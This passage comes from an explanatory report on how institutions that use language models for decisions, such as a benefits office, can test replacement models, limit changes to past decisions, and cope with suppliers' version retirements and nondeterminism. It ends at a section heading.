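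The study's evidence of unannounced model changes comes from two rounds of tests. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 answered 56 of 58 insurance scenarios correctly. In April, under the same alias and with the same instructions, it answered all 74 scenarios in an enlarged set correctly. Only two of the original 58 answers had changed, which could easily be due to chance.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are harder to explain by chance. In March it failed seven of the 68 spacecraft scenarios, each in all ten repeat runs. In April it failed only one. An unannounced change by the supplier would explain this. Aethis says it used the same test software both times, though a fault in that software had earlier made another model, GPT-5.3, look much less accurate than it was. Aethis could not retest GPT-5.3 in April because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

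Fixed rules avoid this kind of drift and cost almost nothing to apply, compared with about two cents per case for GPT-5.4. The main expense is the experts' work on the test cases. An office that rents its model can use this approach, since the office needs the model only to draft the rules.

Cases that need judgment remain difficult. In one of the citizenship tests, an applicant can qualify through an official's discretion, but the official has already made that decision, and the software receives it as a yes-or-no input. A benefits office could similarly encode "refuse anyone who resigned without good cause", but someone or something would still have to decide whether Marsh had good cause. If a language model decides that, replacing the model can change the decision again.

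In the LegalBench test, changing the model that extracted the facts changed at least four of the system's 94 answers, even though the rules were identical. The questions were about hearsay, a rule restricting second-hand statements as evidence. The system was right 90.4 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 86.2 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7.

The office could reduce the problem by writing more detailed rules. If it specified whether an employee has to ask for another shift before resigning, Ruiz and Marsh would get the same answer, and someone at the office would have chosen it. A model or an official would still have to judge unclear requests.

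### When the frozen parts need replacing

No supplier can withdraw CaseLaw's models, because Xiaohongshu trained NoteCap itself and can run the open encoder on its own computers. But people's language changes, and a newer model may eventually describe posts much better than NoteCap does.

Lu and colleagues came close to testing such a replacement when they had other models write the descriptions and kept the encoder, library and voting rule the same. Precision on safe posts was 85.3 per cent with NoteCap, 80.0 per cent with GPT-6.1 Sol and 75.5 per cent with Qwen 3.8 Max. The two newer general models did worse in a system built around NoteCap. The averages don't show how many individual posts received a different label.

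Replacing the encoder would take more work because embeddings from different encoders are not comparable. Xiaohongshu would have to compute new embeddings for all 40,000 cases and reset the similarity threshold for each one. It could keep the moderators' labels, but a post could have different nearest cases and get a different result. Freezing the models delays the replacement problem and lets the institution choose when to deal with it.

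Aethis's rules stay the same when the model that drafted them is replaced. The replacement matters only when the law changes and a new model drafts the revised rules. That model might interpret an old provision differently, and the experts' test cases are supposed to catch this. Aethis acknowledges as an open problem that a wrong rule could pass the tests by coincidence.

### Choosing which stored decisions to recompute

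Some decisions, such as an insurer's risk ratings for buildings, stay in use for years. When a better model arrives, the insurer could rate every building again, but this costs money and replaces some correct ratings with wrong ones. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for choosing which cases to run again and which new answers to accept.

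The method keeps a probability for each possible answer in every case. Suppose the insurer rates buildings as high or low risk, considers both equally likely at first, and has used two models that were each right 80 per cent of the time. Each model's answer multiplies the odds of that answer by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Both models rated the library as high risk, so the odds are 16 to 1 that it is high risk. They disagreed about the school, so the odds there are even, and the insurer has kept the first model's rating of "high".

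A third model is right 90 per cent of the time, but the insurer can afford to run it on only one building. It picks the school because that rating is the most uncertain. The new model says "low", which makes the odds 9 to 1 for "low". The insurer then applies this rule:

change the rating if P(new answer) ÷ P(stored answer) > cost of a negative flip ÷ benefit of a correction

The insurer changes the school's rating if it considers a new error five times as bad as a correction is good, because 9 is more than 5, but keeps the old rating if it considers a new error ten times as bad.

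Suppose the insurer had also run the new model on the library, and the result had again been "low". The odds would still be 16 to 9 for "high", so the rating would not change, even though the newest and most accurate model had given a different answer. But if the models share errors, two matching answers are weaker evidence than odds of 16 to 1 suggest.

Träuble and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 ImageNet photographs, starting with an old model that was 56.5 per cent accurate and updating the stored labels 16 times with successive models:

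| Method | Photographs rerun at each update | Final accuracy | Negative flips over all updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every new answer | 100% | 79.2% | 24,214 |
| Follow the majority of models so far | 100% | 78.9% | 7,352 |
| Cost ratio of 10 | 100% | 77.0% | 2,112 |
| Cost ratio of 10 | 30% | 77.9% | 1,517 |
| Cost ratio of 10 | 10% | 75.2% | 515 |

With the smallest budget, the method avoided about 98 per cent of the negative flips but left about 1,000 more photographs with a wrong label at the end. Rerunning every photograph gave lower accuracy than rerunning 30 per cent of them. The researchers attribute this to errors in the estimated probabilities.

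Caution reduced the accuracy gain more on ObjectNet, a harder collection of photographs unlike those used to train the models. Accepting every new answer raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, while the most cautious version with the smallest budget raised it by only 9. An insurer could similarly keep many outdated ratings if its buildings differ from the cases on which it measured its models' accuracy.

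An institution that rents its models can use this method, because it needs no access to them beyond their answers. The method doesn't need the old model, since the stored probabilities already reflect its answers. It needs a sample of cases with known answers to estimate how often each model is right.

Close cases are a problem for this method too. Träuble and colleagues give the example of a photograph that could show either a zucchini or a cucumber. Because its label stays uncertain, the method may select it again at every update and use up the budget without settling anything. Claims like Marsh's could have the same effect. The researchers suggest separating uncertainty that another model could reduce from uncertainty in the case itself.

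The cost ratio also treats all new errors alike. A benefits office that can legally reopen decisions might want much stronger evidence to take away a benefit than to grant one it had refused. It could set a separate ratio for each type of change.

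## Testing a replacement before it takes over

No method for keeping decisions steady prevents every change, and published rates of change vary too widely for an office to rely on one. The office has to use its own cases to measure how a particular successor changes decisions. The usual tool is a regression suite, a fixed set of cases that the office runs on every new version to find unwanted changes. Software engineers have long used such suites for tests that normally have one right answer and give the same result every time. In a benefits office, a case may have more than one acceptable answer, and the model may decide it differently from one run to the next.

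### Choosing the cases

The office takes its test cases from past claims, using the complete files as the old model received them. For a random sample, the number it needs is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the share of decisions the institution expects the successor to reverse, e is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 per cent. Estimating a 2 per cent reversal rate to within one percentage point (p = 0.02, e = 0.01) takes n = 753 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

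A smaller suite can miss a reversal rate that would affect many people. Suppose the successor reverses no decisions in 300 cases. If its true reversal rate were 1 per cent, this would still happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the office can't rule out a rate near 1 per cent, or about 100 people in 10,000 claims. After a test with no reversals, the highest plausible rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

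Random sampling also picks up few of the claims most likely to change. If 1,000 of the office's 10,000 old claims are close cases, a random sample of 750 will contain only about 75 of them. The office learns more by testing 375 claims from each group and weighting the results:

| Group | Share of all claims | Cases tested | Reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 375 | 3 | 0.8% |
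| Close | 10% | 375 | 45 | 12.0% |

The rate for the whole caseload is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 12.0, or about 1.9 per cent, with a margin of about 0.9 percentage points. Dividing the 48 reversals by 750 would give 6.4 per cent, more than three times that rate.

To find likely close cases, staff can run the old model several times and pick the files on which its answer varies, then add claims that officials argued over. High-stakes claims, such as those where a refusal also means repaying past benefit, need their own group. If the sample happened to include only 40 of them, the true reversal rate could be as high as about 7 per cent even if the test found no reversals.

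### Running both versions

The office runs each file five times on both the old model and the new one, with the same instructions and documents, and counts a reversal when the majority outcome changes. It also runs every file another five times on the old model to see how often the majority changes without a replacement. If that happens in 0.5 per cent of files and the new model's reversal rate is 1.9 per cent, the replacement accounts for roughly 1.4 percentage points. The Reliable Change Index can then show which files changed by more than chance.

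For 750 files, this makes 11,250 runs. At two cents each, roughly what Aethis paid per case for GPT-5.4, the total would be about $225, though long claim files would cost more. Extra runs make the result for each file more reliable but don't add files, so five runs of 150 claims are no substitute for 750 claims.

Taking the majority of five runs can hide the inconsistency an applicant faces, because in service the model decides each claim once. Suppose the old model grants a claim in 80 per cent of runs and the new one grants it in 30 per cent. The chance that one run of each gives different answers is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 per cent. But two runs of the old model would also differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so about half of the inconsistency existed before the replacement.

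Staff should compare the grounds for decisions as well as the outcomes. For each claim they check, they should record the deciding ground from a list agreed beforehand, with entries such as "did not ask for another shift" or "childcare is not good cause". They need to include some claims where the outcomes match, because the reasons may still differ. If the office has reviewed precedents, it can use the same runs to measure violations in forced cases, where precedent dictates the outcome.

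### Judging the disagreements blind

People then read the files on which the versions disagree. For each file, they see the claim and the two decisions, labelled A and B in random order, and mark A as wrong, B as wrong, or both as acceptable. Two people should review each file separately, and a third should settle any disagreement between them. The share of files that need a third reviewer is worth reporting because it shows how much the judgments depend on the reviewer.

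Reviewers who know which version is which may favour the one they are used to, or assume that the newer one is better. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley warns against that assumption in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), an article about medical AI. In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The second diagnosis isn't more likely to be right just because it came from the newer version. Removing the model's name may not be enough to hide which version gave an answer, because versions' answers often differ in length and phrasing. The office can have someone restate both versions' reasons in a standard form.

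Disagreements in which both answers are acceptable still need attention, because they may all go the same way. Suppose reviewers find 25 such reversals, and the successor changed 22 from grant to refusal and 3 from refusal to grant. Twenty-five coin tosses would split at least this unevenly less than once in 6,000 attempts. Each decision is acceptable on its own, but together they amount to a stricter policy that nobody at the office adopted.

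### Setting limits in advance

The office should write down what it will accept before it sees any results. Once a retirement date is close and staff have spent weeks on the new model, almost any result can seem good enough. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends tying each threshold to an action, such as blocking the release or requiring further review, because test results may otherwise not influence anyone. For the benefits office, the list might look like this, with invented figures:

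| Measure | Limit | Action if the successor exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| New errors, all claims | 1% | Do not switch |
| New errors, high-stakes claims | None in the sample | Send these claims to an official |
| Close cases that change | No clear shift in one direction | An official chooses the reading and announces it |
| Unapproved differences from the original record | 5% | Review every group of claims that has moved |

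The limit has to apply to the highest plausible error rate, not the rate in the sample. To be 95 per cent sure that new errors affect less than 1 per cent of claims, the office can accept at most two new errors in 750 random cases. Three would be only 0.4 per cent of the sample, but a true rate of 1 per cent would produce three or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, which is more than the 5 per cent allowed.

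A successor that fails may pass after staff clarify the instructions, for example by stating whether an employee has to ask for another shift. Staff must then test it on new cases. The instructions were revised to fix errors on the old cases, so rerunning those would make the successor look more reliable than it is.

### Running in parallel, then switching

Tests on old files can't show how the successor will handle next month's claims, which may involve new kinds of work or a new document format. Zhou therefore suggests a shadow deployment, in which the organisation runs the new model alongside the existing process and records the new model's outputs without acting on them. An office that receives 200 claims a week would collect 750 comparisons in just under four weeks.

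During testing, the officials who approve decisions should see only the predecessor's drafts. This makes their approvals a poor standard for judging the successor, because an official who has just read a draft refusal is more likely to sign a refusal. Where the two versions disagree, it is fairer to have reviewers judge both drafts without knowing which version wrote which.

Running both models on every claim also gives a much more precise comparison than dividing the claims between them. If each model decided 750 different claims and granted about 60 per cent, the difference between their grant rates would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the office could miss a change affecting hundreds of people a year.

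A limited rollout follows the parallel run, and Zhou would combine it with stopping criteria set in advance. The successor might decide a tenth of new claims for two weeks, and the rollout would stop after any confirmed new error in a high-stakes case. This stage exposes faults that affect only live decisions, such as letters that go out without their reasons. It should be short, because different models may decide the claims of two people who apply on the same day.

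The office needs to be able to return to the old model throughout the rollout. It has to keep the old model's instructions and search settings in working order, name the person who can order a return, and finish the rollout well before the old model's retirement date. Returning would also undo the new model's corrections, so it may be better to send only the affected group of claims back to the old model or to an official.

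Staff who check drafts need preparation too. People who work with an AI system gradually learn when to trust it. Hatherley cites experiments in which an update disrupted that knowledge, and people and system together performed much worse before they recovered. A referee may have learned that the old model was reliable on resignations but unreliable on medical evidence. A short list, with examples, of the kinds of claim on which the two versions gave different results would help the referee adjust sooner.

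Testing continues after the switch because a service can change while keeping the same name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that an Anthropic fault in August 2025 sent up to 16 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong place. By running part of the suite every month, the office might notice such a fault before claimants do.

### Small changes that add up

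A successor can pass every test against its predecessor while the office moves steadily away from its original practice. Suppose each replacement reverses 2 per cent of the decisions still standing. After n replacements, the share that survives is 0.98ⁿ:

| Replacements | Original decisions that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% |
| 3 | 94.1% |
| 5 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 81.7% |

If the model is replaced every year or two, ten replacements take ten to twenty years, and people expect similar cases to be decided the same way over much longer periods than that. Each replacement would have met a limit of 3 per cent, but together they would have changed 18 per cent of decisions, which nobody would have approved as a single change.

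The calculation assumes that no later model restores an original outcome. If reversals fell at random and claims had only two possible outcomes, some would flip back, and about 83 per cent would match the original after ten replacements. Many more would match if the same few close cases kept changing back and forth, and the total would then exaggerate how far the office's policy had moved. Only a comparison with the original record can show which of these has happened.

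The office therefore needs to compare each successor with both its predecessor and the original decisions. Under a 5 per cent limit on differences from the original, the third replacement in the table would fail because it brings the total to 5.9 per cent. The office must store the original files, outcomes and reasons from the start, since it can't recreate them once the first model is gone.

It must also keep that record up to date. If the legislature changes the law, or an official overrules a reading of "good cause", staff should mark the affected test cases with the new expected outcome and the date. Otherwise every later model that follows the new rule will fail those cases.

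### What trials of such tests found

Researchers have built tools that automate parts of this procedure, though not for benefit claims. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) uses metamorphic testing, which alters an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer. For example, a typing error or an extra space shouldn't change the answer, but inserting "not" into a positive film review should change its classification to negative. Alteron runs the old and new versions of a model on the original and altered texts. It compares the versions only on texts whose originals both classified correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't distort the result, and flags a regression if the new version passes noticeably fewer tests.

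The researchers tested Alteron on four versions of a small text classifier, linked by three updates: retraining, compression into a smaller model, and storage at lower numerical precision. Across nine test profiles, each pairing a dataset with a type of alteration, Alteron flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons and rated 11 of them serious enough to block the release. Compression caused the most flags, and lower precision caused only one. All 16 regressions occurred on text with superficial alterations, such as changes to spacing or capitals and typing errors.

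In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46 to 73 per cent, but the share of answers that stayed the same when extra spaces were added fell from 69 to 45 per cent. The starting model was weak, however, and few institutions would see such a large jump between two versions they had deployed.

Alteron would need changes before it could protect an institution's practice. Pass rates fell by as much as 4.8 points in profiles with no flags, so Alteron might miss the 2 per cent shifts that matter here. When the user accepts a new version, that version's results become the baseline for the next comparison. This is convenient for a software team, but it lets small changes add up unnoticed.

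The technique suits close cases because nobody has to know the right answer to use it. Whether Marsh's claim is approved or denied, the result shouldn't depend on Marsh's surname, the order of the documents or a spelling mistake in the employer's letter. An office could make such changes to a few hundred claims and count how often each model's answer changes.

Chishti and colleagues take the perspective of a customer who rents a model. The customer writes down required behaviour with measurable limits, groups the tests by what could go wrong, and blocks an update if any group misses its limit, so that an improvement in one group can't hide a failure in another. In their example of an assistant that writes software, more than 95 per cent of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may fail a security check.

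The trial was small and largely manual. It ran 25 programming tasks on seven Claude models through the ordinary web interface, three to five times each. Database and login code stayed fairly stable, but structured data changed more. One model wrapped its output in extra information, and another wrote in the wrong programming language. A benefits office could have the same problem if its software expects the single word "refuse" and the new model sends a paragraph. Some differences were less clearly faults, such as when models returned empty data because of security concerns.

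One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed one the next. The researchers take this as a sign that the supplier made an unannounced change, but it could equally have been chance, since they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. Five runs are far too few to show that a task never fails. A task that passes all five could still fail 45 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many runs are enough.

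Zhou's framework, which comes from work on a help assistant for clinical research software, covers more of the process. It calls for a fixed set of tests, built from important cases and past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, instructions, search method or document collection changes. The comparison checks for broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and ignores harmless differences in wording. In a decision role, this would miss many inconsistent decisions, because granting Ruiz and refusing Marsh breaks no written requirement. The office would have to add consistency with past decisions as a requirement.

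### When the old decisions are wrong

The main weakness of testing against past decisions is that some of them were mistakes. If the predecessor got 10 per cent of claims wrong, a successor that copied it perfectly would have a flawless score and the same 10 per cent error rate. A better successor might correct half of those errors and make no new ones, but it would change 5 per cent of decisions and so fail a test with a simple 3 per cent limit on reversals.

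Excluding corrections from the limit solves this only if the reviewers can recognise a correction, and only to the extent that they do. Officials who have applied one reading of "good cause" for years may see a departure from it as an error, even if a court would not. Adding a reviewer from outside the office, such as an appeals referee or a claimants' adviser, would make this less likely. Decisions overturned on appeal also provide known errors, but only from cases that someone chose to contest.

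Reviewing disagreements can't reveal mistakes that both versions make. Reviewers should therefore also read some claims on which the versions agree, mixed in with the disputed ones so that they don't know which are which. If they find no mistake in 100 such claims, shared errors could still affect about 3 per cent of all the claims on which the versions agree.

The replacement model's agreement with past decisions is best treated as a measure of continuity. For clear cases, the office also needs a separate test of whether the model's decisions are correct. For close cases, it may be able to measure only continuity.

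### What regulators ask for when a model changes

Regulators of medical devices, high-risk AI systems and banks have all had to decide when a changed model needs a new assessment. Their rules concern whether the changed system still performs acceptably, and none limits how many individual decisions may change.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices agree on updates with it in advance. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The agency reviews this plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025),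 other changes may still need a new submission, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding.

The guidance doesn't apply to benefits offices, but they could borrow the idea. Although an office can't describe a successor that its supplier hasn't built yet, it can agree with its overseer on the test cases, the limits and a procedure for returning to the old model. It can do this years before it needs them, when nobody has a particular model to defend.

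Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI. A change to the system's intended purpose also qualifies. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, and providers of these systems carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside body.

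Replacing the model leaves the purpose of a benefits system unchanged, so the question is whether the provider planned for the replacement and whether compliance suffers. Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness to stay consistent throughout a system's life. A new model could meet this requirement with the same accuracy as its predecessor and still decide hundreds of close cases the opposite way. An office that buys a system and substantially modifies it can also take on the provider's duties under Article 25, so it has a reason to agree with its vendor on who will test a new model. The Act originally set these high-risk duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

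The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. US banks had worked under SR 11-7 for fifteen years, and many writers on AI governance still cite it as current. Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, and the timing and extent of later checks depend partly on how much the model changes. The same applies to models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier won't reveal how they work. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

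A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions themselves) because they are new and changing quickly. Banks therefore have guidance on validating a replacement credit-scoring formula but not a replacement language model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

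The OCC then issued its own framework for bank examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026. The title is the US government's current term for AI in general. The OCC suggests basing controls on the consequences of a failure, so a simple program that can start payments might need more oversight than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that a bank "may" assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. The framework creates no enforceable requirement to do so.

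The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* recommends a full risk assessment when an update adds capabilities or features, and a simpler one or none for minor improvements. That may work for the supplier's own safety checks, but it would be a poor rule for an institution that decides cases. The move from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 looks minor from the version numbers, but it changed who had the burden of proof over a disputed card charge.

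## How long a model version can be kept in service

An office can compare two models only while both are available. Pinning a model version lets the office choose when to switch, within the period its supplier allows. That period has become shorter since 2023. Even a pinned version can give different answers to the same file.

### What pinning fixes

The weights are only one of the things that affect a pinned model's answers:

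| Part of the system | Who can change it | Does pinning fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Supplier | Yes, until retirement |
| Serving software and hardware | Supplier | No |
| Default settings, such as how long the model reasons | Supplier | No |
| Tools, such as web search | Supplier or office | No |
| Retrieved guidance and past cases | Office | No |
| Random variation | Nobody, fully | No |

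If staff add last month's decisions to the store of past cases, the pinned model gets different input and may decide differently. Keeping dated copies of the store and the guidance helps the office tell whether its own changes or the supplier's affected a decision.

Suppliers also withdraw services that customers use alongside a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists two that were scheduled to close on 30 November 2026: stored prompts, which kept customers' instructions on OpenAI's servers, and a platform on which customers ran their own tests. An office that used both would have had to move its instructions and regression tests even if it kept the same model.

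Settings can disappear too. Temperature, written T, rescales the model's probabilities before the software picks a word. If the decision comes down to one word, the formula is:

p_T(grant) = p(grant)^(1/T) ÷ [p(grant)^(1/T) + p(refuse)^(1/T)]

Suppose the model gives "grant" a probability of 55 per cent and the alternative 45 per cent. A temperature of 1 leaves the probability of "grant" at 55 per cent, 0.5 raises it to 60 per cent, and 0.1 raises it to 88 per cent. At zero, the software always picks "grant".

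The October 2026 version of Anthropic's programming interface removes the setting for every model. Earlier versions reject it only for Claude 4.7 and later models and for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through its instructions instead. An instruction can make the model favour one answer more strongly, but the software still picks words at random.

### Why the same file can get two answers

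Identical requests can get different answers even at a temperature of zero. Computers store a limited number of digits and round the result of each step, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. With four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001.

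A supplier's servers process many customers' requests together in batches, whose size varies with the number of requests. In an article quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argues that this variation is the main reason the same model gives different answers to the same question. The software may group its sums differently when the batch size changes. The company rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish their additions in an unpredictable order, because models usually perform no additions of that kind when they answer.

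Most rounding differences have no effect, but when two words are almost equally likely, one can change which word ranks first, and the model then continues its reasoning from a different text. Marsh's file might therefore get one answer at a busy hour and another at night. Thinking Machines Lab published code to address the problem, but an office that rents its model can't install that code on the supplier's servers.

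### Tests of live services

The best-known study of changes in a live service is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, and initially reported that the March version correctly identified 97.6 per cent of a set of prime numbers and the June version only 2.4 per cent. The share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

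The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the first test contained only primes. A model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would show the same drop in accuracy without having lost any ability. When Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, the measured drop in accuracy was from 84 to 51 per cent. The programming test had a similar problem, because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code and the test counted this as a failure even if the code was correct.

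These criticisms concern the model's capabilities, but applicants are affected by its decisions. If a new version starts refusing borderline claims, its ability to grant them does little for the applicants it refuses.

The study compared two dated versions that customers could pin, although people often cite it as evidence that models change without notice. OpenAI kept the March version available until March 2026, so an office that had pinned it could have used it for three years.

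The evidence that suppliers change models without renaming them is weaker. Daily tests of chatbots' political judgments and Aethis's repeated tests of eligibility rules both found shifts that are hard to explain by chance, but neither group could see whether the supplier had changed the model.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Colin Priest's 2026 study of complaints, included a direct check for drift. GPT-4o-mini read US consumers' complaints about financial companies and chose between no action, a correction without payment, and payment. Priest set the temperature to zero. To check for drift, he had the model decide 100 of the complaints again, each in 36 different wordings.

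The new decisions matched those from about two days earlier in 97.2 per cent of cases. For a second set of texts, which GPT-4o-mini had first decided on the same day as the new decisions, the match was 97.6 per cent. If the service had changed substantially between the two dates, the older decisions should have matched much less often. The model's average generosity did not change either. The 2 to 3 per cent of decisions that did not match probably reflect random variation. But a comparison across two days can't show that a service stays stable for a year.

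Rewording a complaint changed the outcome more often than rerunning the model did. Two wordings of the same complaint led to different decisions about payment 3.8 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3 per cent with GPT-5-mini. Some rewordings had accidentally changed a fact, but excluding those that two other models flagged barely reduced the rate for GPT-4o-mini. A pinned model could therefore treat Ruiz and Marsh differently just because they described the same events in different words.

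Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This reduced differences between social groups in GPT-4o-mini's decisions but did not clearly make individual decisions more stable. Taking a majority vote over three styles reduced disagreement about payment only from 4.1 to 3.6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

An office can monitor its own service in the same way. Suppose repeated runs on one day disagree in 2.5 per cent of cases. If the office reruns 200 stored files every month, it should expect about five changed decisions each time. Twelve or more would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so the office would have good reason to ask the supplier what had changed. The check would miss many smaller shifts. If the rate of changed decisions doubled to 5 per cent, for example, the count would reach twelve in only about three months out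 of ten.

### Notice periods and service lives

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants, such as models for programming. Previews may get only two weeks. OpenAI can give less notice if safety or compliance requires it. These minimums are fairly new, since OpenAI's list of retirements did not include them in November 2025. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

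The table calculates service lives from the date of each version to its retirement or scheduled retirement:

| Version | Version date | Retirement date | Service life | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
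| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |

The actual service life can be slightly shorter because a model may go on sale after its version date. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that OpenAI went ahead with its planned October shutdowns, switching off older versions of GPT-4 and o1 on the 23rd.

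In this table, the versions from 2023 and 2024 lasted about two to three years, while those from 2025 lasted 12 to 21 months. Anthropic also gives less notice of retirements than it used to. It gave users of Claude Opus 3 about six months, but its four most recent notice periods were all within two days of the 60-day minimum.

Sixty days leaves little time for testing. If the office runs both models in parallel for four weeks and then does a two-week limited rollout, it has 18 days left to review disagreements and revise its instructions. It would be safer to start testing before the notice arrives.

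Anthropic makes this easier by publishing the earliest possible retirement date for each active model. An office leaving Claude Opus 4.5 when it retires on 22 January 2027 might find that Opus 4.8 agrees best with its past decisions. But Anthropic could retire Opus 4.8 as early as 28 May, four months later, whereas it promises to keep Opus 5.5 until at least 22 September. The office would have to decide whether closer agreement with its past decisions is worth the risk of having to replace the model again sooner.

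A supplier's recommended replacement can change during the notice period. In July 2026 OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to users of GPT-5, but it later changed its recommendation to GPT-6.1 Sol. The recommended model may also behave differently from the one it replaces. OpenAI's Ted Sanders, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that preventing regressions on every prompt was impossible, especially where customers had tuned their prompts to an older model's quirks.

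### The short notice for GPT-4o

OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027. The trade site Digital Matters points out in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) that this is half the notice OpenAI promises for generally available models, and that the company gave no reason.

OpenAI's list of retirements in July did not include these versions, so an earlier warning doesn't explain the gap. The models also don't seem to belong in the three-month category, which OpenAI reserves for specialised variants and image generators. The safety and compliance exception could allow shorter notice, but OpenAI did not invoke it in the announcement. Two weeks earlier, it had given users of GPT-5.1 the full six months.

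On 30 October, a customer on OpenAI's forum objected to a shutdown "without required notice". The shutdown date had not changed by 26 November, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). An office that needs six months' notice should therefore try to get that written into its contract rather than rely on the general policy alone.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. Unlike them, it reasons before answering by default, which Digital Matters warns can slow responses and break older software. An office that had pinned GPT-4o would have to test a new kind of model over Christmas and New Year.

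### Fine-tuned versions and resold models

Some customers fine-tune a supplier's model by training it further on their own examples. An office might use a thousand reviewed decisions to teach GPT-4.1 its reading of "good cause". OpenAI now shuts down fine-tuned versions when it shuts down the base model, so the office would lose this training on 14 January 2027.

OpenAI has not always retired fine-tuned models along with their base version. When it announced the retirement of an early GPT-3.5 version in November 2023, it told customers that models they had fine-tuned from that version would not be affected. It later scheduled fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models to shut down in October 2026.

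The office can't simply repeat the training on a successor. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026. It also moved up the date existing customers lose access, from 6 January 2027 to 15 December 2026, according to Digital Matters. The office would have to convey its reading of "good cause" through written instructions or past cases, which may affect the new model differently from fine-tuning.

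An office that gets its model through another company must follow that company's retirement dates. Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Anthropic's service set their own schedules. An unsigned answer on Microsoft's support forum gives 31 March 2026 as the retirement date for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on standard deployments, and 1 October for some other deployment types, including reserved capacity. OpenAI itself will keep the same version available until January 2027.

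Users of finished products can get even less notice. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its programming assistant 25 days. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, although it left the model available to developers. A small tribunal whose staff draft decisions in ChatGPT would have had 15 days to adapt, much less than an office with its own software.

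### Ways to keep a version longer

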